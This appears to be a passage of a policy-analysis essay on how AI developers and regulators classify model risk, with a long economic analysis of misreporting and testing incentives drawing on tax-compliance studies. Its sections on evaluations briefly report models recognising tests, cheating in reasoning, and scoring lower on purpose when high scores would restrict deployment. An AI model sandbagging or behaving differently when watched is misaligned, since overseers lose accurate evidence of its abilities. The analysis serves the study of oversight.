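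Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. This result matters most for classification because, without a defined tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether a company has put its thresholds in the right place, and its own staff may not be able to either. Many thresholds also depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

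Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not how well companies carried them out, so the scores aren't error rates. A company with a vague document may still make sensible decisions. They also acknowledge that their standard is demanding for such a young field. But they found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. Two honest employees applying the same text could well disagree too.

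### When the company can move the line

Unlike an importer who finds the tariff confusing, an AI developer can rewrite the rules it applies to its own models. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 and amended it four more times by July. Its AI research threshold had three different wordings in less than five months.

Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote its policy in February because it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", governments had been slow to act, and some of the safeguards planned for stronger models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model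 in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

OpenAI had made its own allowance for rivals in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that this could extend to releasing a model with critical risk. OpenAI argues in its Preparedness Framework that a rival's unprotected release raises the danger everyone already faces, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, and judge that it added no meaningful risk. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival. Critics such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute still saw a race to the bottom.

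Both companies' provisions about rivals affect only what follows from a rating. OpenAI could still rate a model High while requiring weaker safeguards for it. That probably does little to make the classification less accurate, but it makes an accurate classification less useful. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concludes in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, although many people thought the policy was binding.

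The smaller amendments affect accuracy more directly, and some improve it. In May, Anthropic replaced its threshold wording on new biological and chemical weapons, which many models already met if it was read literally. The threshold now depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain what counts as well-funded and define "otherwise" as a world with only the AI of 2023. Two assessors are much more likely to agree on whether a model meets this test than on whether it gives "significant help".

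The July amendment is harder to judge. Someone had asked what would happen if AI progress held steady overall, but only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might well continue without accelerating. That is reasonable, but it excludes a case that a fair reader could have included under the earlier text. Anthropic does publish a log of its changes with reasons. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without such logs, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Even the developer can find this difficult. In the log, Anthropic describes its April changes as mostly clarifications, then says that the one to this threshold involved "some substantive changes".

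### Lines that lawmakers wrote

Risk categories can be unclear even when the company doesn't write them. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the risk categories of the EU AI Act into an online questionnaire and had 78 practitioners at one large company use it to classify AI systems. Eleven used it on their own projects while researchers watched. The other 67 worked alone, and the software recorded their clicks.

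Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the same one, which asks whether another EU product law covers the system and requires an outside assessment. The AI Act lists 20 such laws, and few engineers know them all. The eleven under observation also struggled with the term "safety component", which can determine whether a system is high-risk. The Act defines it differently from the EU's rules on machinery. Several misread the question about prohibited practices and considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of its intended purpose, which often led them to the wrong category.

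Of those in the observed group who answered a follow-up question, only half felt confident using the tool by themselves, even though they had more help than the statute alone offers, including definitions and worked examples. People also don't always use the help available. The 67 people rated access to an expert as the most valuable support, but only about 9% opened the expert's contact details.

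Schnitzer and colleagues didn't check the answers against correct ones, so their study gives no error rate. It covers a single company and excludes general-purpose models. It is still direct evidence of honest misclassification, because nobody in the exercise stood to gain from a wrong answer.

The Act defines some risk categories more clearly than others. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), researchers had an AI system sort generated scenarios into the Act's categories. They scored it with F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 when there are none. The system scored 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones, but had trouble distinguishing limited from minimal risk, which the Act does not define clearly. This is somewhat reassuring, because those two categories carry the lightest duties. But generated scenarios are probably more clear-cut than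 real products, and an F1 score of 0.85 still means a fair number of mistakes.

### Would a number be better?

Legislators can avoid most of these problems by using a bright line such as training compute. Two accountants with a developer's training records should arrive at nearly the same total, and neither has to make a judgment about bioweapons. But the total is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and it gets worse with time.

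Suppose developers learn to train models three times as efficiently each year, as in Anthropic's example. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year is over the American line of 10^26. Next year a developer could train an equally able model with about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is under that line. Two years after that, such a model would take about 7.4 × 10^24, which is below the European line as well, so neither law would cover it even though it would be just as dangerous.

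The compute count also doesn't measure what a developer trained the model to do. A small model trained on biological data could be more useful to a weapon-maker than a much larger one that writes advertisements. The count doesn't include the effect of better tools that users later give a model, either.

A capability standard, unlike a compute threshold, refers to the thing people fear, but capability can't be measured directly. The European rules on general-purpose models combine the two. They presume capability from compute and let the developer contest that presumption. Compute then helps decide which developers have to examine their models closely, but the results still depend on the quality of the tests.

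### What the tests get wrong

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the effect was probably small, but the effect can be large. Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its result on the code-speed test when Anthropic changed the scaffold.

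Contamination has the opposite effect. If the answers to a test were in the training data, the model may recall them, and its score will overstate its ability. To avoid this, OpenAI built a new version of one of its tests for Astra. Cheating can also inflate a score. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of it.

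A different problem arises when models do so well on a test that it can no longer separate them. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure, since most of the tasks behind the original measure had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A developer with a threshold at 24 hours could not have determined from this result which side the model was on.

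Harder tests help for a while. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that capabilities were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot had shown time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, models would be able to do tasks four times as long as the current best model can manage in about eight months. New tasks are also expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

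Those human timings are also a source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of ten hours could then be anything from about four to 23 hours. The doubling time barely changed, so METR's trend is much more reliable than its figure for any one model, but a determination is about one model.

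The abilities that matter most for automated research are the hardest to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its staff grade the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful, though newer models' designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

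### When the model knows it is a test

AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures this ability, describes how it can bias results in both directions. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being watched, or badly because it recognizes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Developers can't simply correct for this effect, because researchers disagree about its size. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that artificially raised or lowered models' awareness of being tested. Behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said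 they were in a test. That finding is only partly reassuring, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A model's ability to recognize tests is the biggest problem for thresholds about loss of control, which depend on what the model would do when nobody is checking. For thresholds about weapons or hacking, the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do, and test recognition matters only if the model underperforms on purpose. METR judged it unlikely that GPT-5 had done this, based partly on the model's reasoning and partly on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions. Although METR is an outside tester, it therefore relied on the developer for some of the facts.

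### From a score to real harm

Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle what the model can do outside the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. Models did substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

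*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmarks and the companies' figures cover different kinds of task, so these ratios shouldn't be used to convert one into the other. They do suggest that a developer who relies on benchmarks alone could overestimate how dangerous a model is.

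Developers may not get better evidence in time to judge a model. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory to learn whether models help people do dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and the company says stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

### Why absence is harder to show

One break-in to a hardened system under honest conditions is enough to show that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts.

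Some of this uncertainty is statistical. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a 3% success rate, the chance of 100 straight failures is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A developer that sees 100 failures therefore can't confidently rule out a 3% success rate, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would expect about 30 successes. The calculation also assumes that the attacker's method is no better than the developer's. No number of failures with one scaffold can rule out a higher success rate with another that nobody has tried.

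Developers used to avoid this problem by using easy tests. A model that can't answer a textbook question about viruses is very unlikely to help anyone make one, so failing the easy test was good evidence that the model couldn't do the harder task. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. Those tests therefore no longer provide strong evidence that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high.

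### What "cannot rule out" does to the errors

Precautionary classification is one way to decide these unclear cases, and an invented example shows its drawbacks. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are actually over a threshold and 80 are under it, with the following test results.

| Test result | Models truly over | Models truly under |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly over | 10 | 2 |
| Unclear | 8 | 18 |
| Clearly under | 2 | 60 |

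A developer that rates a model as over the threshold only when the evidence is clear will miss 10 of the 20 dangerous models (50%) and wrongly restrict 2 of the 80 harmless ones (2.5%). If it instead rates every model as over the threshold unless it can rule that out, it will miss only 2 dangerous models (10%) but wrongly restrict 20 harmless ones (25%).

The precautionary developer makes more mistakes, 22 compared with 12. It accepts 18 extra false alarms to avoid 8 misses, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than 18/8 = 2.25 times as much harm as a false alarm. It surely does when the threshold concerns weapons that could kill thousands of people. But the developer still misses the two dangerous models that looked clearly safe, which is the kind of miss that poor elicitation produces.

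The rule also becomes less informative as the tests become too easy. Suppose that 30 of the 60 harmless models in the bottom row improve enough on the easy tests to move into the unclear row. The precautionary developer now restricts 50 of the 80 harmless models, or 62.5%, and catches no additional dangerous ones. Of the 68 models it now rates as over, 18 are truly dangerous, compared with 18 of 38 before. The rule may still be worth following for the gravest harms, but a high rating gives the public much less information, and the developer pays for many more unnecessary safeguards.

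## When does it pay to misreport, or not to look?

A developer that cared only about its own costs could get a low rating for a dangerous model by misreporting its results or by not looking very hard for dangers. Economists, writing mostly about taxpayers, polluters and manufacturers, have worked out when each strategy is profitable.

### Evasion as a bet

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard theory of tax evasion in 1972, treating hidden income as a bet. A taxpayer who declares everything ends up with a known amount of money, while one who hides some income ends up richer if the tax authority doesn't find out and poorer if it does.

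Hiding an amount of income e saves t × e, where t is the tax rate. The authority finds out with probability p. In the 1972 version, it then charges a penalty rate θ (higher than t) on the hidden income, so the average gain from hiding it is (t − pθ) × e.

Shlomo Yitzhaki corrected this in 1974. Tax laws often set the fine as a share of the tax evaded, not of the income hidden. If that share is f, an evader who is caught pays the tax plus the fine, or (1 + f) × te, and the average gain becomes

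te − p(1 + f)te = te × [1 − p(1 + f)].

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, therefore evades if p(1 + f) < 1. To make honesty pay, the authority would have to catch more than 83% of evaders if the fine is 20% of the evaded tax, or more than half if the fine equals the evaded tax.

This condition no longer depends on the tax rate. In the 1972 version, a higher rate makes hiding income more rewarding, but it also leaves people poorer and, on the usual assumption, less willing to gamble, so evasion could go up or down. In Yitzhaki's version, the fine grows along with the tax, which leaves only the second effect, so higher tax rates should reduce evasion, a result many people find hard to believe.

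Dislike of risk limits how much people hide, but it doesn't make them fully honest. Hiding one dollar risks so little that even a cautious person should do so if the average gain is positive.

An importer who misreports goods under a lower tariff line can't choose how much duty to evade, because the two rates are fixed. Suppose that goods worth $1 million belong on a 25% line but look much like goods on a 2.5% line. Misclassifying them cuts the duty from $250,000 to $25,000, saving $225,000. If customs catches 5% of such entries and collects the evaded duty plus an equal fine, the importer loses 0.05 × $450,000 = $22,500 on average and comes out $202,500 ahead. To remove the expected gain, customs would have to catch half of these entries or raise the fine to 19 times the evaded duty, about $4.3 million on a $1 million shipment.

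The gap between the two duty rates matters once cheating itself costs money. If altering the goods or arranging the paperwork costs $60,000, the importer still gains $142,500. If the gap were only five percentage points, misclassifying would save $50,000 in duty, or $45,000 after the average penalty, which is less than the $60,000 cost.

### Why don't more people cheat?

The simple theory predicts far more tax evasion than actually occurs. Suppose a taxpayer could hide $10,000 of income taxed at 30%, and the authority audits one return in a hundred and collects the unpaid tax plus a 20% fine. Hiding the income gives the taxpayer a 99% chance of gaining $3,000 and a 1% chance of losing $600. Ordinary caution can't explain why anyone would refuse that gamble, yet most people in rich countries declare most of their income.

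One explanation is that the audit rate is the wrong value for p. An employee who underreports wages that the employer also reports to the tax authority is almost certain to be caught. At p = 0.95, even a 20% fine gives p(1 + f) = 1.14, so evasion loses money on average. Audits can also uncover evasion from earlier years, which has the same effect as a larger fine.

The rival explanation is that people have moral or reputational reasons to be honest. Let m be the dollar value a person puts on the harm to their conscience or reputation from evading one dollar of tax. The person then evades if p(1 + f) + m < 1. If p really is 1% and f is 20%, m has to be about 0.99 to keep someone honest, so the person must mind cheating almost as much as losing the money. Some people surely do, but that is a lot to assume of a whole population.

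Comparing how people report wages and cash income can test whether fear of detection or conscience keeps them honest. If it is mainly fear of detection, people who report their wages honestly should still hide cash income that nobody else reports, whereas conscience should lead them to report both. AI developers are more like people with cash income, so the answer affects how far we should trust them.

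### A smaller penalty for confessing

An authority can also offer violators a smaller penalty if they confess. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that this can save money without encouraging violations. In the paper's simplest case, the authority examines each firm with probability p, at a cost of c per examination, and imposes a penalty s on every violator it finds. A firm breaks the rule if its benefit is at least ps, the average penalty. If the authority offers a guaranteed penalty r for confessing, a violator will confess if r ≤ ps. Setting r equal to ps leaves the average penalty and therefore deterrence unchanged, but the authority saves the cost of examining the firms that confess.

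Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms break a rule, the authority examines 10% of firms at $20,000 each, and the penalty is $1 million. Without confessions, it carries out 100 examinations for $2 million. If it reduces the penalty to $100,000 for firms that confess, all 300 violators come forward, and it examines 10% of the other 700 firms for $1.4 million. It saves $600,000 and collects the same $30 million in penalties, because 300 payments of $100,000 equal 30 payments of $1 million.

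Confession also gives firms that dislike risk the certain payment they prefer, and an early report of a toxic spill gives people a chance to contain it. But in this example the saving disappears if each confession costs more than about $2,200 to process. The threat of examination also has to remain, because if p falls to zero, no violator will pay anything to confess.

The discount for confessing must be steep when detection is unlikely. At p = 10%, someone who confesses can be charged at most a tenth of the full penalty, and Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were often too small. Their formula is hard to apply to taxes and duties. The importer in the earlier example expected to lose only $22,500 by misclassifying, so it would confess only if its total bill were no higher than that, a tenth of the duty it had evaded. Customs could hardly offer that while honest importers paid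 in full. Anyone who found evasion worthwhile in the first place would rather stay silent than pay the whole tax, even without a fine. An authority that waives only the fine will therefore hear mostly from people who made an honest mistake or who have come to think they are likely to be caught.

Some violators also stay silent because they don't know they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A reduced penalty can't persuade that firm to confess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, describes protections modelled on schemes that address this problem. A company can get a reduced penalty or immunity if it discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, so it has a reason to look for violations as well as to confess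 them.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A law that requires companies to disclose what they know can give them a reason to learn less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models this with firms that can pay to test how harmful their product is. In the model, customers bear the harm and buy less if they expect more of it.

Suppose a firm's profit, in millions of dollars, is (10 − h)², where h is the average harm customers expect from one unit of its product. The true average harm is equally likely to be 2 or 6. A firm known to have the safer product earns $64 million, and one known to have the more harmful product earns $16 million. If nobody knows, customers expect a harm of 4 and the firm earns $36 million.

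If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests earns either $64 million or $16 million, which averages $40 million, compared with $36 million if it doesn't test. The test is therefore worth $4 million. In general, the test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), where π(h) is the profit and E is an average.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm announces good news and keeps quiet about bad news. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never tested. If half the silent firms are hiding bad results and half never tested, customers expect a harm of 5 and every silent firm earns $25 million. A firm that tests has an even chance of good news, which raises its earnings to $64 million. If the news is bad, it stays silent and still earns $25 million. The test is therefore worth 0.5 × (64 − 25) = $19.5 million.

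A firm whose test costs $6 million would run it under voluntary disclosure but not under a duty to disclose. With this kind of demand, the information is worth $8 million to society, twice its value to a firm that must disclose it, so the duty discourages a worthwhile test. But the duty also ensures that customers hear any bad news firms find. Polinsky and Shavell found that either system can be better overall.

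The problem would disappear if the government could regulate testing directly. A firm that has to test can't avoid bad news, so a duty to disclose wouldn't affect how much it learns. But regulators can only require tests they know how to specify. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules that required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. Specifying tests would be harder for an AI regulator. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the science of evaluating AI capabilities is still at an early stage, and people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use.

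### Making ignorance expensive

Liability can give firms a reason to test without requiring a particular test, but its effect depends on the details of the rule. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compared several rules, and *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) restated Shavell's results and added insurance. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Courts can judge that care by what the firm knew, or they can treat the failure to find out about the risk as negligence in itself.

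Suppose an accident would cost either $100 million or $300 million, with equal odds, and a firm can run a test to learn which. It can spend $1 million, $4 million or $9 million on precautions, which leaves an 8%, 6% or 4% chance of an accident. To minimize the total of precautions and expected damage, the firm should spend $1 million if an accident would cost $100 million and $9 million if it would cost $300 million. If it doesn't know which, it should spend $4 million. The table shows the firm's average cost, not counting the test.

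| Rule | Firm finds out | Firm doesn't find out | Gain from finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $15 million | $16 million | $1 million |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | $5 million | $4 million | −$1 million |
| Negligence, with a duty to find out | $5 million | $16 million | $11 million |

Finding out lowers the total cost of precautions and accidents from $16 million to $15 million, so it is worth $1 million to society. Under strict liability, the firm receives exactly that benefit. When courts judge the firm by what it knew, it pays only for precautions, which are cheaper on average if it stays ignorant, so it would refuse even a free test. A duty to find out reverses this, but it can lead the firm to overspend, since the firm would pay up to $11 million for information worth $1 million to society.

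Insurance can weaken these incentives. Under strict liability, an insured firm that doesn't look has a predictable cost of $16 million, while one that looks faces a cost of either $9 million or $21 million. A cautious firm may choose not to look, accepting a higher average cost for certainty. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurers can prevent this with a policy that leaves a firm equally well off whichever kind of risk it discovers.

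The good-faith exception in California's SB 53 could discourage or encourage testing, depending on how courts apply it. If a court asks only whether a false statement was reasonable given what the developer knew, a developer that hardly tested is easier to defend, but weak testing becomes a legal risk if the court also asks what a reasonable developer would have found out.

### How much elicitation would a developer pay for?

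An AI developer has less to gain from a good test result than the manufacturers in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis. Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not the developer's customers, so customers have little reason to pay more for a model that is below a weapons threshold. The public also usually assumes that a model is below the threshold until the developer announces otherwise. The developer therefore risks a bad result by testing and gains almost nothing from a good one.

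Let q be the chance that a model is over the threshold, and g the amount by which extra elicitation raises the chance of discovering this. The extra elicitation costs k. A high rating costs the developer L in safeguards and delay. Without the rating, the model does serious harm with probability a, and the developer itself bears a loss of A. If safeguards fully prevent the harm, the developer's average gain from the extra elicitation is

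q × g × (aA − L) − k.

If aA is less than L, this is negative even when the testing is free.

Suppose that q = 10% and that another $5 million of elicitation raises the chance of discovering a dangerous ability from 20% to 80%. A high rating costs the developer $100 million. Without it, a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, of which the developer bears $500 million. The extra work changes the rating 6% of the time, and each time the developer spends $100 million to avoid an average loss of $25 million. Including the cost of the work, the developer loses $9.5 million on average. For society as a whole, the same work brings an average gain of 0.06 × ($500 million − $100 million) − $5 million = $19 million.

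A heavier fine for lying wouldn't change this decision, because a developer that never ran the tests has nothing to lie about. Requiring developers to run the tests could change it. If an auditor had a 50% chance of noticing that the developer had skipped them, a $20 million fine would be just enough. Strict liability for the full $10 billion would also work, provided the developer could pay.

Changing the default to a precautionary rule, like the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, gives a developer a strong reason to test, because it has to pay for the safeguards if it doesn't. But it also gives the developer a reason to test badly. Weak tests are cheaper and, with the same figures, would clear 98% of models, compared with 92% for thorough tests. Precautionary classification therefore needs some outside check on the quality of elicitation.

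A developer can easily get low scores on capability tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models scored lower than usual on such tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. A developer that put little effort into elicitation could easily miss this. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, and that competition shortens the time for adversarial testing. The incentive is real, but the paper also calls self-evaluation structurally incapable of ensuring safety. The theory doesn't support that claim, because the incentive to look depends on who pays for the harm and what happens to a developer that doesn't look.

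### A handful of large firms

Taken literally, the invented figures imply that developers would do almost no voluntary testing for dangerous abilities. They do a good deal, so the simple theory is too pessimistic about them, as it is about taxpayers. Several of its assumptions are a poor fit for a few large, closely watched companies.

The theory assumes that the test has no other use. In cybersecurity it often does, because a developer that wants to sell a model to people who defend computer systems needs to know how well it finds flaws. Hardly anyone would buy a model for its ability to help make a virus or evade its developer's monitoring. Developers are therefore probably least tempted to avoid testing in cybersecurity, and more tempted to avoid it for biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI was open about Astra's cyber rating and silent about loss-of-control tiers, which fits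 this pattern, though loss of control is also much harder to test for.

Staying silent about test results should hurt a well-known AI developer more than an obscure manufacturer. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, firms with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for firms that never tested. Everyone knows that the leading AI developers test their models, so their silence about a threshold looks more suspicious. That suspicion discourages silence only if customers, investors or regulators act on it. It is also a weak deterrent for models used only inside the company, because outsiders may not know they exist.

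The chance of detection, p, is much harder to estimate for AI than for tax or customs, where an authority can calculate it from thousands of examined returns. There are too few AI determinations to do that. The chance probably rises after release, when many outsiders can try the model. For an internal model, it may depend almost entirely on employees.

A company also has more than one decision-maker. The researchers who want a larger elicitation budget may not be the executives who would answer for a missed launch, and a company can stay officially ignorant of something several of its staff strongly suspect. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that reporting schemes for companies often also protect the employees involved, but schemes for employees who come forward are rare. Offering leniency only to the company may do little for an evaluator who is worried about a result.

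The assumptions about penalties fail in a more worrying way. Yitzhaki's condition relies on a fine that grows with the amount evaded. If the law caps the fine at a fixed maximum, misreporting becomes a better bet as the cost of a high rating rises. Strict liability has a similar limit, because a company can't pay more than it has, and the severe harm that OpenAI's thresholds address could easily exceed that. Courts would also have to trace the harm to a particular model.

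Finally, Polinsky and Shavell assume that every firm sells a different product, so one firm's test reveals nothing about another firm's product. But leading AI models resemble each other, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model also gives the public a reason to suspect its rivals' models. The rivals learn something useful without paying for the test, while the developer that ran it pays for the safeguards.

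## What do tax studies show about who reports honestly?

Most people report their wages accurately, but many hide part of their cash income. Fear of detection therefore seems to keep more taxpayers honest than conscience does, although conscience plays some part. The evidence comes from random audits and from experiments in which tax authorities sent warning letters to only some taxpayers.

### Wages and cash

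The best-known study, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), analysed an experiment in Denmark on a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and others had already reported, and a good deal on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark.

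The next year the authority sent randomly chosen people from both halves letters threatening an audit. Both the letters and an audit the year before led people to report more of the income that no third party reported, but neither had any effect on income that third parties did report. The letters help to separate lies from mistakes, because the threat of an audit can deter someone who meant to leave income out but doesn't teach anyone how to fill in a form. A threat may also make an honest person check the figures again, so some of the increase could still be corrected mistakes.

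American figures show the same pattern on a much larger scale. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. The percentages below come from audits of 2014–2016 returns, as reported in *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The dollar amounts are 2022 projections from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

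| What third parties report | Examples | Share of income misreported | Tax lost in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything, and the payer withholds tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| Nearly everything | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% | $22 billion |
| Some of it | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% | $71 billion |
| Little or nothing | One-person businesses, rents, farms | 55% | $179 billion |

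The shares are net, meaning the IRS subtracts overstated income from understated income. Withholding may explain part of the difference between 1% and 6%, since an employee who wants to cheat has to get back money the employer has already sent to the government, but wages also differ from pensions and dividends in other ways.

These were still the latest figures in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The IRS was due to publish an update in autumn 2025 but has delayed it, according to Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The 2022 projections assume that people behaved as they had in 2014–2016, so they can't show whether Americans have become more or less honest since then.

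The table doesn't prove that outside reporting causes all of the difference. People who dislike paying tax may choose to work for cash. A self-employed plumber also has many more ways than an employee to make an honest mistake, such as misjudging which costs count as business expenses.

### How much of it is lying?

GAO used IRS audits of a random sample of tax returns to estimate how accurately the roughly 21.5 million Americans with a one-person business reported their business income. About 28% reported it correctly. About 65% reported too little, by an average of about $13,500, and 7.5% reported too much, by an average of about $3,500.

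People who overstated their income cost themselves money, so they presumably made honest mistakes. If honest mistakes were equally common in both directions, they would explain 7.5 of the 65 percentage points of understatement and leave 57.5 unexplained. This is a rough estimate, because it is easier to forget a cash payment than to imagine one, so honest mistakes probably favour the taxpayer. Still, forgetting would have to be very common to explain a gap this large.

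The IRS can't say how much of the tax gap is deliberate. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimated that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud, which is between a sixth and a little under half of the $696 billion tax gap projected for 2022. The comparison is loose, because GAO used several simulations, including one of the shadow economy, and data from 2018 to 2024. But even the top of the range is far below the whole gap, which also includes tax that people reported honestly but paid late.

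### What happened in Minnesota

In 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue tried threats, help and moral appeals on about 47,000 taxpayers. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996), written by the project's director, describes the results. In January, the tax commissioner wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen people to tell them that the department would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and that it might also look at earlier years if it found irregularities. The department compared them with a control group of 3,449 who received nothing.

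Among people with incomes up to $100,000, those who received the letter reported an average of $1,131 more income than the control group and paid $87 more state tax, an increase of about 6%. The sample contained too many business owners and people on very low incomes. After correcting for that, Coleman estimated the increases at $573 and $41. The $41 increase could be due to chance. But the amount people still owed when they filed, which is a more precise measure, rose by $51, and that was very unlikely to be due to chance.

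Opportunity to underreport made a large difference. People with business or farm income who also paid tax in quarterly instalments paid $186 more, almost 10% of their state tax. Everyone else in these income groups paid only $36 more. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) found no statistically significant effect on people without business or farm income.

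Some people acted as though they already knew they had underpaid. In the group that responded most strongly, the letter's recipients made an average of $338 more in advance payments before filing, which could reduce a penalty. That amount is probably an overestimate, because the department found this group by searching the data for the largest effects, and the group includes only about 1% of taxpayers.

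Moral appeals were less effective. The department sent about 20,000 people a letter explaining that taxes pay for schools, health care and snow removal, and it had no clear effect. Another 20,000 received a letter saying that most Minnesotans pay what they owe and that a small number of cheats account for most of the unpaid tax. They reported and paid modestly more. This suggests that people care somewhat about what others do, though Coleman acknowledges that some recipients may have taken the letter as a warning.

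The department offered 3,448 taxpayers a special telephone line for questions about both their state and federal returns. If mistakes were the main problem, this help should have made reporting more accurate, but the offer changed neither reported income nor tax paid. Only 14% of the taxpayers called, slightly fewer than usual, so the result is weak evidence about what good advice could do for people who use it.

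### Why some rich filers reported less

The letter seems to have had the opposite effect on some people with incomes over $100,000. Their reported tax "fell sharply" relative to the control group, according to Blumenthal and colleagues.

Coleman is more cautious about the same experiment. The average fall was $288, but top incomes vary so much from year to year that the true effect could have been anywhere from a fall of about $5,100 to a rise of about $4,600. The only statistical test that detected a fall ranks the changes and ignores their size, so it can't estimate the fall in dollars. Some rich filers also reported more income. In the letter group, 21% reported certain extra items of income that the state taxes, compared with 13% of the control group.

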